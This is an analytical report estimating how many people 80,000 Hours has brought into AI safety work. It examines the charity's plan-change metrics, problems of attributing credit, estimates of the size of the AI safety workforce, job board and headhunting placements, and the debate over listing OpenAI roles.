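# How Many People Has 80,000 Hours Brought into AI Safety?

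## What does 80,000 Hours do, and what would count as bringing someone into AI safety?

80,000 Hours is a London-based charity that researches which careers do the most good and gives free advice on how to enter them. It is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded it in Oxford in 2011, and it developed within effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find out how to do the most good they can. For about a decade, its staff have considered the risk of catastrophe from artificial intelligence the most pressing problem to work on. Over the same period, AI safety, the field that tries to reduce that risk, has grown from a very small group to perhaps a few thousand people. It is hard to establish how much of that growth is due to 80,000 Hours, partly because the charity has sent people into many causes and partly because "due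 to" can mean several things.

### The charity and its turn to AI

In its early years, 80,000 Hours strongly emphasised earning to give, or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. From about 2015 it moved towards recommending direct work, especially in research, advocacy and policy. AI has topped its list of problems since 2016, according to 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), though staff effort on it varied over time and between programmes. In the notes to its December 2018 review, 80,000 Hours named AI policy and AI safety research among the paths it most wanted people to enter, alongside operations management and global priorities research. Someone whose career it changed in those years may therefore not have gone into AI safety.

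In April 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it was narrowing its focus. Staff would put their proactive effort into helping the world get safely through the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that can compete with humans at most economically valuable cognitive work. They thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, sooner than most of them would have predicted five years before, and that people could still shape the laws and norms around it. In early 2026 they changed the date to "within the next decade", because they now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030. Existing articles on other causes stayed online, and the job board kept listing non-AI jobs but set a higher bar for them. 80,000 Hours expected the podcast to change more than advising, because the podcast had covered a wide range of topics while advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI. Figures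 for advising before 2025 therefore probably lean further towards AI than figures for the podcast do. Also in April 2025, the charity became independent of the Effective Ventures group, which it had been a project of.

As of its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours runs a website, a podcast and a video programme that explain the risks and what people can do about them. It also runs a job board, a headhunting service that suggests candidates to employers, and an advising service that offers free one-to-one calls and introduces people to experts. Its intended audience is English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45. An extra reader or viewer costs the charity almost nothing, so the website can reach many people who will never change jobs. Advisers have limited time, so they prioritise the applicants they think they can do the most good by helping.

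### From reader to worker

People seldom go straight from reading a web page to a new job. In the 2018 notes, 80,000 Hours staff wrote that someone typically reads their material for several years and is gradually persuaded. The reader may come to accept that AI safety matters, or notice a career they had not considered, such as machine learning research or government. They then meet people in person through an advising session, a conference or a local effective altruism group. An adviser might help them settle on one option and introduce them to people already in the field. Almost all of the most valuable career changes the charity had recorded involved some contact of this kind, either with its own team or with the wider community.

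Zac Kenton's case follows the pattern closely. In 2016 he was a doctoral student in London planning an academic career in theoretical physics. He came across effective altruism in 80,000 Hours' career guide, became involved in the community and decided to switch towards AI safety. After his PhD he worked as a data scientist at a company where some colleagues shared his interest. An adviser at 80,000 Hours put him in touch with safety researchers and helped him plan how to publish in machine learning. By the time the notes were written, he held a postdoctoral post at Oxford.

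The charity also asked people what had mattered most. Its staff sort career changes into bands by estimated value. Among 39 people in the second-lowest band in 2018, 21 named the online research and 12 named advising. Among 13 people in the next band up in 2017 and 2018, five named advising, four named a conversation with someone in the community, and two named the online research. These samples are small and cover all causes, but they suggest that the community around the charity contributed substantially to the career changes. The community also supplied many of the readers. Of 22 people in the second-lowest band who said in 2018 how they first found 80,000 Hours, eight had come through effective altruism.

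In 2018, people typically reported a change of plan about a year after joining the newsletter. Staff took a further two years on average to record a change in the higher of those two bands, because they usually wanted to see that the person had followed through. In a later appeal to donors, 80,000 Hours estimated that people change their plans one to four years after the main year in which they use its services. On that estimate, someone who first engaged with the charity after the 2025 announcement would change course between 2026 and 2029. Most of the career changes now on record come from the period when the charity still promoted many causes.

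### Four meanings of influence

Discussions of the charity's influence on AI safety often run together four claims about a person who now works in the field:

- They heard of AI safety through 80,000 Hours, for instance from an article or a podcast episode.
- They got help from it, such as advice on which degree to take or an introduction to a researcher.
- They found their job through it, by way of the job board or a headhunter's list.
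- They would not be in the field without it.

Any of the first three can be true while the last is false. Caleb W, another case in the 2018 notes, was a policy adviser in the New Zealand government when he applied for advice in 2017, and he was already committed to reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). 80,000 Hours helped him look at options abroad, and he went to Georgetown University for a master's degree in security studies. He thought there was an under 50% chance that he would have been on that path anyway, but that he would still have been aiming to reduce existential risk, from a less prestigious course or a government job at home. So 80,000 Hours very likely improved his career but did not recruit him to the cause.

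Carina Prunkl is a stronger example of recruitment. She had planned to become an academic philosopher of physics until she learned about the importance of AI governance from the charity's research. Its advisers then pointed her towards a research programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where she went on to work on the ethics and governance of AI. But nobody can know whether a colleague or a news story would otherwise have led her into the same field a year or two later.

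A job found through 80,000 Hours is easier to verify, but it is weaker evidence that the charity brought someone into AI safety, because the person may have worked in the field for years and used the job board to change employers. When 80,000 Hours judges whether its headhunting made a difference, it looks for cases where the employer was not otherwise considering the candidate and the candidate had not applied by another route. This is a sensible test of whether the person would have got that particular job anyway, but it doesn't show whether they would have found a different one in the same field.

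80,000 Hours mainly measures its success in plan changes, which fall somewhere between helping people and recruiting them. In 2018, a plan change counted only if the person told 80,000 Hours that they had shifted their career plans because of it and expected to do more good as a result. Staff then rated the change partly on how likely it was to have happened anyway. In its appeal to donors, 80,000 Hours describes plan changes more loosely, as major decisions that people say they "might not have done without us". A plan change can concern any cause, and it can be an intention that has not yet led to a job.

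Bringing someone into a field ordinarily means that they would not be in it otherwise. This is the last of the four claims, and it is hard to test because of how the charity selects people to advise. In 2018 its advisers looked for applicants with good chances of entering a priority career. They described one typical strong applicant as someone who had studied a quantitative subject at a leading university, had become interested in AI safety through the website, and now wanted advice and connections. Such people are more likely than most to succeed, with or without help. A high rate of entry among people who had advising calls would therefore be little evidence that the calls made the difference, unless one could compare them with similar people who had none.

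Recruiting someone into AI safety also doesn't necessarily enlarge the field. If an employer has one vacancy and a suitable second choice, a recruit who takes the job may displace someone else who would have entered the field. In that case, 80,000 Hours has brought the recruit into AI safety without making the workforce larger, though it may have made it better.

### Who gets the credit

Even if it were certain what each person would have done without 80,000 Hours, adding up the impact claimed by different organisations could overcount or undercount the total, because several organisations usually contribute to the same career. 80,000 Hours illustrated this in 2018 with an invented person, Sally, whose career change is worth 50 units of good. Group A spends 49 hours helping her and group B spends one hour. If both groups are necessary, removing either loses all 50 units, so each can truthfully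 claim a counterfactual impact of 50. Their claims add up to 100, twice the good done. If either group's help would have been enough alone, removing one changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero even though Sally's career change still produced 50 units of good.

One remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result into shares that add up to the total. Each contributor's share is the amount it adds when contributors join one at a time, averaged over every possible order. If both groups are necessary, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds 50. Each group is second in one of the two orders, so each gets an average of 25. If either group would suffice, the first adds 50 and the second adds nothing, so each again gets 25.

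| | Counterfactual credit (A, B) | Sum | Shapley value (A, B) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups necessary | 50, 50 | 100 | 25, 25 | 50 |
| Either group sufficient | 0, 0 | 0 | 25, 25 | 50 |

Neither calculation takes hours into account, so group B gets as much credit for one hour as group A gets for 49. The Shapley value also depends on who counts as a contributor. If Sally counts as one, because nothing happens without her, each group's share falls to about 17 units when both groups are necessary and to about 8 when either would be enough. By 2018, staff at 80,000 Hours had considered other ways of sharing credit and found major drawbacks in each, so they kept using counterfactual impact while acknowledging its faults.

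In a headcount, the 50 units become one person in the AI safety workforce. If that person needed both the charity's website and a local effective altruism group, each organisation can report one recruit, and a reader who adds the reports together will count two. According to the 2018 notes, reading and personal contact were both close to necessary in most of the highly valued cases, which suggests this happens often. The same problem arises within 80,000 Hours, whose staff estimated that they would have to divide their figures for advising by two or three to separate its effect from that of the charity's other work.

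Which measure to use depends on its purpose. A funder who wants to know what the field would lose if 80,000 Hours closed and every other organisation carried on needs the counterfactual figure, even though other organisations may count some of the same people in theirs. Comparing the charity's share of the workforce with the shares of universities, training programmes and friends requires dividing the credit so that the shares add up to 100%.

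### How many people work in AI safety?

Calculating any such share also requires a count of the people working in AI safety, and good counts are scarce. The best-documented recent one, from September 2025, was about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with around 600 at 68 organisations doing technical safety research and around 500 at 45 organisations doing governance, policy, advocacy and similar work. It was based on a list of organisations and an estimate of the relevant staff at each. A similar exercise gave a figure of about 400 for 2022.

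The list undercounts some organisations and overcounts others. It counts 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where a researcher at the centre would have said 18, and it omits Anthropic's policy staff. It also includes Apart Research twice and counts 25 people at a Cambridge centre, though one insider guessed that only about a quarter of that centre's work concerns the risks of transformative AI.

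80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) cites the figure of 1,100 but suggests that it may be too low because it covers only organisations that call their work AI safety. The article estimates that "a few thousand people" are focused on the most important risks from AGI, and 80,000 Hours repeats that number in its May 2026 strategy. Neither source offers a breakdown. A reply to a reader on the newsletter of Benjamin Todd, the charity's co-founder, mentions newer, then unpublished estimates that 80,000 Hours commissioned, and puts the number of people working on misalignment alone (AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) at thousands rather than tens of thousands. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) guessed that the AI companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few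 hundred people.

Much of the variation between estimates comes from whom they count. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) gives 80,000 Hours' earlier estimate of about 400 people working directly on the problem, with a 90% range of 200 to 1,000. It adds about 800 people in complementary roles, a number Hilton called highly uncertain. Including them triples the total. A few thousand is the more believable estimate for everyone paid to reduce catastrophic risks from AI in 2026, including support staff, but there is better evidence for a minimum of 1,100.

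The choice affects any claim about the charity's share. If 80,000 Hours had brought in 300 people who still work in the field, they would make up 27% of a workforce of 1,100 but 10% of a workforce of 3,000. The comparison should include only people still in the field, because a headcount covers only those working there at the time. The charity's records of career changes accumulate from year to year and include some people who have since left AI safety or never found a job in it.

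## How many career changes has 80,000 Hours counted, and how many led to AI safety?

By the end of 2022, 80,000 Hours had tracked 604 plan changes across all causes and estimated the true number was closer to 2,000. It does not appear to have published a cumulative figure for AI safety. The most informative breakdown is for 2017, when about 20 of the 50 larger changes seem to have been towards work on AI. The charity has redefined a plan change several times, so adding its yearly totals would combine counts of different things.

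### Early counts

80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* reports 107 plan changes by December 2013. To count, a person had to report a shift of at least 20% in how likely they were to pursue some mission, cause or next step. They also had to credit 80,000 Hours, and there had to be a plausible story about how it had caused the shift. A student who raised their estimated chance of going to medical school from 55% to 75% after reading an article would just qualify. A plan change could therefore be a stronger leaning towards a career the person already favoured.

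Staff found 58 of the cases through a survey, 20 by following up with people they had coached, 19 through a blog post and 10 from their own knowledge. They thought they had probably overstated their influence, because the people in these cases supported the charity and about a quarter knew its staff personally.

Few of these early changes involved AI. In a random sample of 20 people, 12 had become more likely to earn to give, and three had moved towards reducing existential risk, of which AI is only one source. If the whole group matched the sample, about 16 people moved towards existential risk work, but the sample is so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

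By the end of April 2015 the total was 188, according to 80,000 Hours' *Our impact*. The definition was now simpler and covered anyone who said that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their intended career path in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. The charity's 2017 tables do not match these early totals. They show only 96 plan changes for 2013 and 2014 combined, fewer than the 107 the charity had reported by the end of 2013. Staff must have dropped some of the early cases or entered them under later years.

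### Points

The count then grew quickly, mainly because staff recorded many small changes. 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) reports 3,216 changes by November 2017, but staff had rated half of them only 0.1 and just 100 of them 10. They used these ratings to calculate impact-adjusted significant plan change (IASPC) points. For example, two changes rated 10 and one rated 1 make 21 points. If a fourth person made a change rated 1,000, the total would rise to 1,021, and that person would account for 98% of it.

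80,000 Hours recorded its only change rated 1000 in 2017. Annual points fell from 2,211 that year to 1,713 in 2018, but would have risen by about 30% without that one person. That change also made up about a sixth of the 5,981 points recorded by the end of 2018, although more than nine in ten of the changes counted were rated 1. IASPC points are therefore almost useless for estimating how many people entered a field.

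The individual ratings are more informative. According to 80,000 Hours, a typical rated-100 change was someone becoming an AI strategy researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute or OpenAI. Starting graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety was typically a rated-10 change. Staff thought of a rated-10 change as a roughly 10% or slightly higher chance of succeeding in a rated-100 option. About a quarter of the rated-1 changes were people pledging to donate part of their income through Giving What We Can, a related charity. Most of the changes that brought people into the AI safety workforce should therefore be among the roughly 150 rated 10 or higher by the end of 2018.

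For the most valuable changes, staff interviewed the person, wrote a case study and asked outsiders to estimate the value of the change. If someone had started AI safety research, for instance, they would ask a couple of researchers in the field to guess the person's potential. Staff themselves judged how much 80,000 Hours had influenced the change, and 80,000 Hours (2019) reported that their adjustment for what would have happened anyway ranged from 20% or lower to 80% or higher. Staff also lowered ratings when people did not follow through. By the end of 2018 they had downgraded nine changes rated 10 and recorded five cases where they thought they had made someone's career worse.

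Some readers doubted that these adjustments went far enough. When 80,000 Hours (2017) posted a summary of its review on a forum, a commenter asked why it did not count only the recruit's advantage over the next-best candidate for the job. Todd replied that organisations in effective altruism were short of talented people, so an extra candidate was valuable even if an organisation could have hired someone else. The commenter had the impression that these organisations usually had several good candidates to choose from. If so, some of the people whose career changes were rated merely displaced other recruits.

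### The rise in 2017 and the fall in 2018

80,000 Hours recorded 50 career changes rated 10 in 2017, up from 19 in 2016. It had stopped giving workshops and assigned two people to one-to-one advice after finding that appeals on specialist pages attracted very promising applicants. The page on risks from AI, which ended with an offer of help to anyone who wanted to work on AI safety, had about 3,000 unique views and brought in one or two excellent candidates each month.

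In 2018 the number of rated-10 changes fell to 38. Staff thought they had become stricter, which might have lowered the figure by about 20%, but they could not rule out that advising had become less effective. Rated-1 changes fell from 632 to 487, mainly because staff put less effort into finding them. They had removed several prominent survey appeals from the website, and the number of people completing the impact survey dropped from 6,680 to 3,909. Rated-100 changes rose from two to ten, but these mostly resulted from work in earlier years.

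Changes towards technical AI research also declined, because 80,000 Hours had raised its standard for recommending it. In early 2018 some leading people in AI safety told staff that entrants should be capable of getting into one of the world's top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. The charity chose the top ten as its standard. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* acknowledges that some people it had advised in 2017 were still following the older recommendation. Staff were not sure enough of the new standard to suggest that these people switch, and thought they had good fallback options in AI policy, engineering and earning to give. But some of the people the charity had counted as moving into technical AI safety in 2017 probably had worse prospects in the field than their advisers had believed.

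### What replaced points

In 2019 80,000 Hours concluded that it had been too credulous. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at its main funder, Open Philanthropy, had followed up with some of the people behind the top changes in the 2018 review. She asked them in more detail what would have happened otherwise, and some described the charity's role as significantly smaller than it had claimed. She estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the charity's impact on the tracked changes by a factor of two. When staff re-examined their records, five changes formerly rated 100 or higher, about a quarter of the 21 recorded by the end of 2018, failed the new standard.

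This is the strongest published evidence that the early figures were too high, because someone outside the charity went back to the people concerned. It doesn't follow that half of them would never have changed career without 80,000 Hours. Impact can also shrink if the charity only brought forward a move the person would have made later. Staff thought they had been especially too optimistic about people with existing ties to effective altruism, because that community often helps people change careers on its own. Many people who enter AI safety have such ties.

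The charity replaced points with two systems. "Top plan changes" are the few cases that staff think account for most of the value, and they investigate each in depth. "Criteria-based plan changes" are quicker to assess. In the charity's 2022 survey, someone qualified if they had taken a different job or graduate course and there was at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. This standard is clearer than the old ratings, but it is low. If everyone only just met it, seven in ten would have made the same move anyway.

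In the *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, Todd (2020) reported 188 criteria-based plan changes and a net 11 new top plan changes, after adding 12 and removing one that no longer met the criteria. He also wrote that the charity had probably produced fewer plan changes in 2018 and in 2019 than in 2017, despite a higher budget. His leading explanation was that readership had grown rapidly between 2015 and 2017, bringing in a new audience, some of whom were easy to persuade.

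Staff also used the case studies behind the top plan changes to calculate "discounted, impact-adjusted peak years", or DIPYs, which measure value in years of work. In a 2023 discussion of the 2021–2022 review, the staff member who had run impact evaluation at 80,000 Hours called DIPYs the closest he had come to a single measure of success, but listed serious problems with them. They took hundreds of hours to compile, lagged by years and captured a small fraction of the charity's impact. Different raters often disagreed, and people might give flattering answers because 80,000 Hours staff were asking the questions. The charity also could not publish the case studies, so outsiders cannot check them. At the time of the discussion, staff had not repeated the analysis since 2020.

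### From 604 to 2,000

The total of 604 by the end of 2022 must use a narrower definition than the earlier counts, since 80,000 Hours had already recorded almost 2,000 rated-1 changes by 2018. The estimate of 2,000 plan changes also uses the narrower definition, and it includes changes that 80,000 Hours never heard about.

The only reason the charity gives for estimating 2,000 plan changes rather than 604 is that it expects to find out about only a fraction of them. The two figures imply that staff hear of about 30% of cases. 80,000 Hours (2023) summarised its work in 2021 and 2022 mainly through measures of engagement, such as listening time and advising calls. It gave no total for plan changes and no method for estimating how many staff had not heard about.

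80,000 Hours' records very likely miss some career changes. Most readers never fill in a survey, and the 2018 figures show that reports fall when staff ask less often. The missing changes are probably weaker on average, because people who had an adviser, or who feel they owe the charity a lot, are easier to find and more likely to reply. A better test would be to ask everyone at a set of AI safety organisations how they entered the field, then check how many of those who credit 80,000 Hours were already in its records. Until someone does this, 604 is the number of reports that staff accepted, and 2,000 is a guess at the right order of magnitude.

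### How many of the changes were towards AI safety?

The breakdowns by cause are patchy:

| Period | What staff counted | Total | Information on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| To December 2013 | Shifts in plans of 20% or more | 107 | 3 of 20 sampled moved towards reducing existential risk of any kind |
| To April 2015 | Changes of intended career path | 188 | None given |
| 2017 | Rated-10 changes | 50 | About 20, or 40% |
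| 2018 | Rated-10 and rated-100 changes | 48 | Fewer towards technical research than in 2017 |
| 2020 review | Top and criteria-based changes | 11 net and 188 | None in the published summary |
| To end of 2022 | All tracked plan changes | 604 | None given |

The 2017 figure combines "over 15" graduate students aiming to do technical AI safety research with five people who had shifted towards AI policy or strategy. It excludes people in operations and management roles at AI research organisations because the review has no count of them. It may include a few technical students whose career changes staff had recorded in earlier years.

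Very few of these people were doing AI safety work yet. One of the technical group had published a paper on AI safety, and three more were working on theirs. Staff estimated that 30% of all 50 people with rated-10 changes that year had not yet passed a major milestone, such as getting an offer from a graduate programme. Another 30% had passed one but were still building skills or credentials, and 40% had begun to have an impact.

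For 2018, 80,000 Hours reported that all the changes rated 100 and most of those rated 10 focused on global catastrophic risks or on "meta" work, such as building effective altruism. These figures set an upper limit on the AI share but don't show what it was. If 40% of the 604 tracked changes were towards AI, there would be about 240. This estimate is unreliable because the earliest changes were mostly towards earning to give, while technical AI safety was the advisers' largest focus area in 2017. The estimate also counts changes of plan, so the number of people who went on to work in the field would be lower.

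### How strong are the individual cases?

One of the clearest AI cases 80,000 Hours has published is Cullen, a Harvard law student who was already interested in effective altruism. Cullen had planned to fund donations through a career in corporate law, or to specialise in prisons or the environment. In 2017 an adviser suggested AI policy instead and introduced Cullen to specialists. Cullen found an internship through them, and later received a job offer from the Center for the Governance of AI. Both Cullen and 80,000 Hours thought this would have been quite unlikely without the charity. The case is persuasive because Cullen had a different plan beforehand and each step after the advice is on record.

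Michael Page left a career in law partly because of an 80,000 Hours article. He first worked as a manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism and later advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. He estimated that 80,000 Hours had brought him into direct work two years earlier than he would otherwise have come.

The claim that 80,000 Hours brought Zac Kenton, the former physicist, into AI safety is based on his having read its career guide before he turned to the field. But the published account includes no estimate of what he would have done otherwise, and his later colleagues might have drawn him into AI safety anyway.

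80,000 Hours makes weaker claims about the best-known people it lists. 80,000 Hours (2025) includes the AI safety researchers Neel Nanda and Ethan Perez among the plan changes it had added to its website since 2023. On its page for donors, it presents Nanda as an example of how it has helped people "on their path to working on AI safety", which is not a claim that it recruited him. For Perez, the listing implies only that he made a major decision he might not have made without the charity. Neither case shows what a typical plan change looks like, since 80,000 Hours chose which stories to publish.

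### The 2022 user survey

In 2022 the charity surveyed its users. According to its summary, 61% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as the most influential on their careers out of a range of resources connected with effective altruism. The next figure in the summary is 7%, for the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The way staff recruited respondents makes the 61% a poor guide to users in general. 80,000 Hours (2022) invited anyone who had ever interacted with it to spend about 20 minutes on the survey, which favours people who care about the charity. Staff also emailed everyone they had advised, people they knew they had helped into specific jobs, and people with recorded plan changes. Team leads sent personal messages to people their programmes had affected. Staff did email some people they had rejected for advising, but those people are unlikely to have offset this bias. Inviting known beneficiaries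 is a reasonable way to find plan changes, but not to estimate how common they are. A coding error also hid 14 key questions from a significant part of the audience, and staff had to ask them to come back and answer.

Just over 1,000 respondents said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, and staff identified 266 criteria-based plan changes among them. Staff judged 19 of these to be the most impressive cases of counterfactual impact and another 69 to be moderately impressive, which together make up about a third of the 266. The plan changes were spread across causes. In the survey, 59% of respondents considered AI safety and policy to be among the world's most pressing problems, but they could choose as many problems as they liked, and 49% chose climate change. These answers reflect what the charity's users believe, so they don't measure how many of them work on AI.

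### Audience figures and advertising

Since 2022, 80,000 Hours has published little on plan changes. Its review of 2023 to mid-2025 contains mainly lead metrics, with some job placements. The time people spent with its content grew 30% between 2022 and 2024, to about 579,000 hours a year, and newsletter subscribers doubled to 563,000. Advising calls fell slightly, from 1,423 to 1,317 a year.

Audience figures have been an unreliable guide to career changes. In 2018, engagement with the website and podcast grew by 60%, and staff wrote that they would be surprised if this did not lead to more highly rated plan changes in the following years. Two years later, Todd judged that neither 2018 nor 2019 had matched 2017, though some of that audience may have changed careers after he wrote.

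Readers who come through advertising seem particularly unlikely to change career. In 2017 the charity spent $11,000 on Facebook adverts aimed at people in their twenties who were students or graduates of top universities. The adverts brought in about 3,500 newsletter subscribers. After six months, these subscribers had submitted 13 coaching applications and made three rated-1 plan changes, and the charity had marked eight more people as possible rated-10s. Staff decided not to expand the campaign.

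80,000 Hours later advertised on a much larger scale, spending $4.8 million on social media adverts and sponsorship of YouTube creators over the two and a half years to mid-2025. The results generally met or exceeded its expectations. But when staff analysed the impact in the second quarter of 2025, they found that the adverts were not attracting particularly promising users as cheaply as they wanted. They cut planned marketing spending from about $3 million a year to about $1 million and moved their effort towards unpaid content, especially video. Many recent subscribers may therefore be less likely than earlier readers to end up working in AI safety.

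## How many people have found AI safety jobs through its job board and headhunting?

In 2024, 80,000 Hours' job board and headhunting service probably helped 50 to 120 people get AI safety positions, including fellowships and other temporary posts. The range is wide because the charity hears about only some of the people it helps, and most of its published figures combine all causes.

### What counts as a placement?

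The job board is a curated list of vacancies that employers have advertised publicly. Users apply directly to the employer, so 80,000 Hours doesn't see who gets hired. It finds out later from users who report back and from surveys of employers.

80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, which covers the second half of 2025, counts fellowships, contract work, volunteer positions and scholarships as placements, as well as jobs. Staff are especially keen on the Horizon Fellowship, which places people with technical expertise in US policy roles, and on MATS, which pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors. It makes sense to count programmes like these because many people enter the field through them. But they are temporary, and someone who found MATS on the job board and later found a research job there too could appear in the records twice.

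Jobs on the board are not necessarily in AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours, it lists roles that could help solve a pressing problem and roles that build the skills, connections or credentials to do so later. Staff normally spend less than a minute looking at each vacancy when they already know the employer and the type of role.

### How many placements has the job board produced?

By its mid-2025 review, 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found positions through its job board in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Staff thought the true number of placements could be up to three times as high, because reports of them are late and incomplete. For 2024, that would mean up to about 430.

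80,000 Hours reported in its update that a later survey of 91 organisations found about 181 new placements. Finding so many in one survey suggests that the earlier records were missing a large share. But some of the 181 people may have been hired well before 2024, so adding them all to the figures for 2024 and 2025 would be wrong.

The survey also asked employers about the quality of applicants. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, people from the job board made up about 20.8% of top candidates. Median satisfaction with the board was 8 out of 10, the same as in 2024, although the board was sending more weak candidates than before. These results suggest that employers find the board useful, but they don't show that it supplies a fifth of the field's new staff, because a top candidate may not get the job and half of the organisations surveyed are missing from the figure. The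 organisations that track where applicants come from may also be the ones that rely most on the board.

80,000 Hours breaks down its placements by employer, not by cause. On its donor page, it names several AI safety organisations where people have found jobs through its job board: GovAI, which studies AI governance; Redwood Research, which does technical safety research; METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities; and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley.

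Clicks give a rough estimate of the share of placements that were in AI safety. Users clicked on vacancies about 962,000 times in 2024, and about 240,000 of those clicks (25%) were on AI safety and policy roles. If the same share of placements were in AI safety, they would account for about 35 of the 142 known placements, or about 105 if the true number of placements was three times as high. Adding the 14 or 15 people known to have found roles through headhunting gives the range of 50 to 120.

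This estimate could be too high or too low. AI safety jobs may attract more applicants per vacancy than other jobs, in which case a smaller share of clicks would lead to a hire. But AI safety organisations are probably overrepresented among the employers who keep in touch with 80,000 Hours, so the placements it knows about may lean towards AI. Some career-building roles the board lists outside its AI category also lead into AI safety.

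The share has probably risen since. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports that the number of AI-related jobs on the board grew throughout 2023, levelled off in 2024 and reached a new high in January 2025. Staff also began featuring AGI-related roles more prominently after the charity narrowed its focus that spring.

### Headhunting

The headhunting service has placed far fewer people than the job board, but there is better evidence that it affected who got the job. A hiring manager describes a role, and staff send back a list of people who might suit it. The staff don't try to persuade candidates to apply, and they don't help the employer assess them. 80,000 Hours ran the service from 2018 until January 2021 and stopped because early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective. It restarted the service in 2023, partly because there were more jobs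 in AI safety, policy and security to fill.

For its stricter count, the charity includes only people whom the employer was not already considering. It has published several sets of figures, and they don't agree:

| Published in | Period | Searches | Known placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 fundraising appeal | Since 2018 | Not given | About 27 |
| Mid-2025 review | 2024 | 129 | 15 |
| Page for donors | 2024 | 165, at 52 organisations | 14 |
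| Mid-2025 review | Since 2023 | 491 | 24 |
| August 2026 job advertisements | Since 2025 | 187 in the latest quarter | More than 40 |

It is unclear from the mid-2025 review whether the 15 cases date from 2024 or the first part of 2025. In the review, 80,000 Hours describes them as roles that probably would not have been filled otherwise, but its page for donors says only that these particular people probably would not have filled them. The charity's test supports only the donor page's claim, since an employer who had overlooked one candidate could still have hired another.

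The 491 searches and 24 placements amount to about one placement for every 20 searches. The eventual rate should be higher, because hiring takes months and staff ran 100 of the searches in the second quarter of 2025. They had just introduced an automated system that cut the human effort per search from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes. By the end of the year they had shifted their effort back towards searches that combine AI with human judgement, because they believed a few excellent lists for top organisations were more useful than many good ones.

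More recent figures come from the charity's own job advertisements. In *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*, De Santis reports that the headhunting service has helped place more than 40 people since 2025. She adds that roughly half the people hired for the roles it searches for were never in its database of more than 16,000 candidates. In another advertisement, *Talent Database Lead*, 80,000 Hours estimates a one-in-six chance that the list it sends an employer includes the person eventually hired.

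One in six is much higher than one in 20. Part of the difference is probably due to people who were on the list but got the job without its help, because the employer already knew them or they applied on their own. It is also unclear whether all 40 recent placements meet the stricter test, as "helped place" could cover looser cases.

If they do, the service has made perhaps 70 to 80 placements since 2018. Not all were in AI safety. More than 70% of the 27 placements reported in *80,000 Hours spin out announcement and fundraising* came from searches between 2018 and 2020, when the charity was recruiting for a wider range of causes. Even in 2023, only about half the searches were for AI-focused roles, but since 2024 most have been for AI safety organisations.

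### Advising calls

Advising reaches many more people than headhunting does. In 2024, 80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications for advice and held 1,317 calls, about one for every seven applications. Applications had increased tenfold since 2020, but the charity has few advisers and has become more selective.

People who had a call in 2024 rated its usefulness at 6.03 out of 7 on average. The yearly average has stayed between 5.88 and 6.03 since 2020, so it is little help in judging whether advising has become better or worse at changing careers. People might also rate a call highly even if it didn't change their career or bring them into the field. For instance, an adviser might reassure a doctoral student that their existing plan is sound, or help someone realise that AI safety would not suit them.

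Advisers now also approach talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon and offer them calls. This is a sensible use of their time, but will make it even harder to tell how many people would have entered the field anyway.

### Why a placement is not a recruit

A count of placements includes people who already worked in AI safety and only changed employers. They probably make up a larger share of hires than on most recruitment sites, because the field has few employers and the job board covers nearly all of them, so people already in the field have good reason to check it.

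Many of those hired would have found the same job without the board. Every vacancy on it is public, and someone keen to work at METR can look at METR's website. The board is more likely to have made the difference for people who did not know that the employer existed or that it hired people with their skills. Headhunting is more likely than the board to have made the difference, though its test covers only whether the person would have got that particular job without it.

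Nor do placements show who stayed. A fellow, for instance, may have gone back to their previous career when the fellowship ended.

Placements also can't be added to the 604 tracked plan changes, because the same person may be in both counts. On its page for donors, the charity gives "taking a particular job" as an example of a plan change. A physics student who decides to work on AI safety after an advising call in 2021, then finds a research post through the job board in 2022, could be both a plan change and a placement. An experienced safety researcher who changes employers through the board is a placement but probably not a plan change. To combine the two counts, someone would have to match the names in both sets of records.

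### Do jobs at frontier AI companies count?

People have also used the job board to find roles at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some critics think such jobs speed up the development of dangerous AI and that the board should not list them. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* says that some of the listed jobs at these companies had nothing to do with safety and looked more like lobbying or engineering support.

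The argument became more prominent in July 2024, when the LessWrong user Raemon published *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*. Raemon wrote that OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on controlling superhuman AI, provided nowhere near that much, and then disbanded the team. Raemon added that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it, and that several had said publicly or privately that its safety culture was inadequate. Raemon accepted that a few people might do good there if they had a clear plan for dealing with the company's culture, but thought a job board was the wrong way to send people to such a company because it gives its users little context.

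Conor Barnes, who runs the board, agreed with much of the criticism. He said that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritise existential safety, and that the board had recently stopped listing OpenAI's more loosely safety-related roles. It would continue to list jobs there in information security and direct safety work. He argued that even if OpenAI were reckless, the world would be safer if its models did not leak to competitors, and that its safety researchers could do important work even with little power within the company. He also said that a listing was not an endorsement of the employer.

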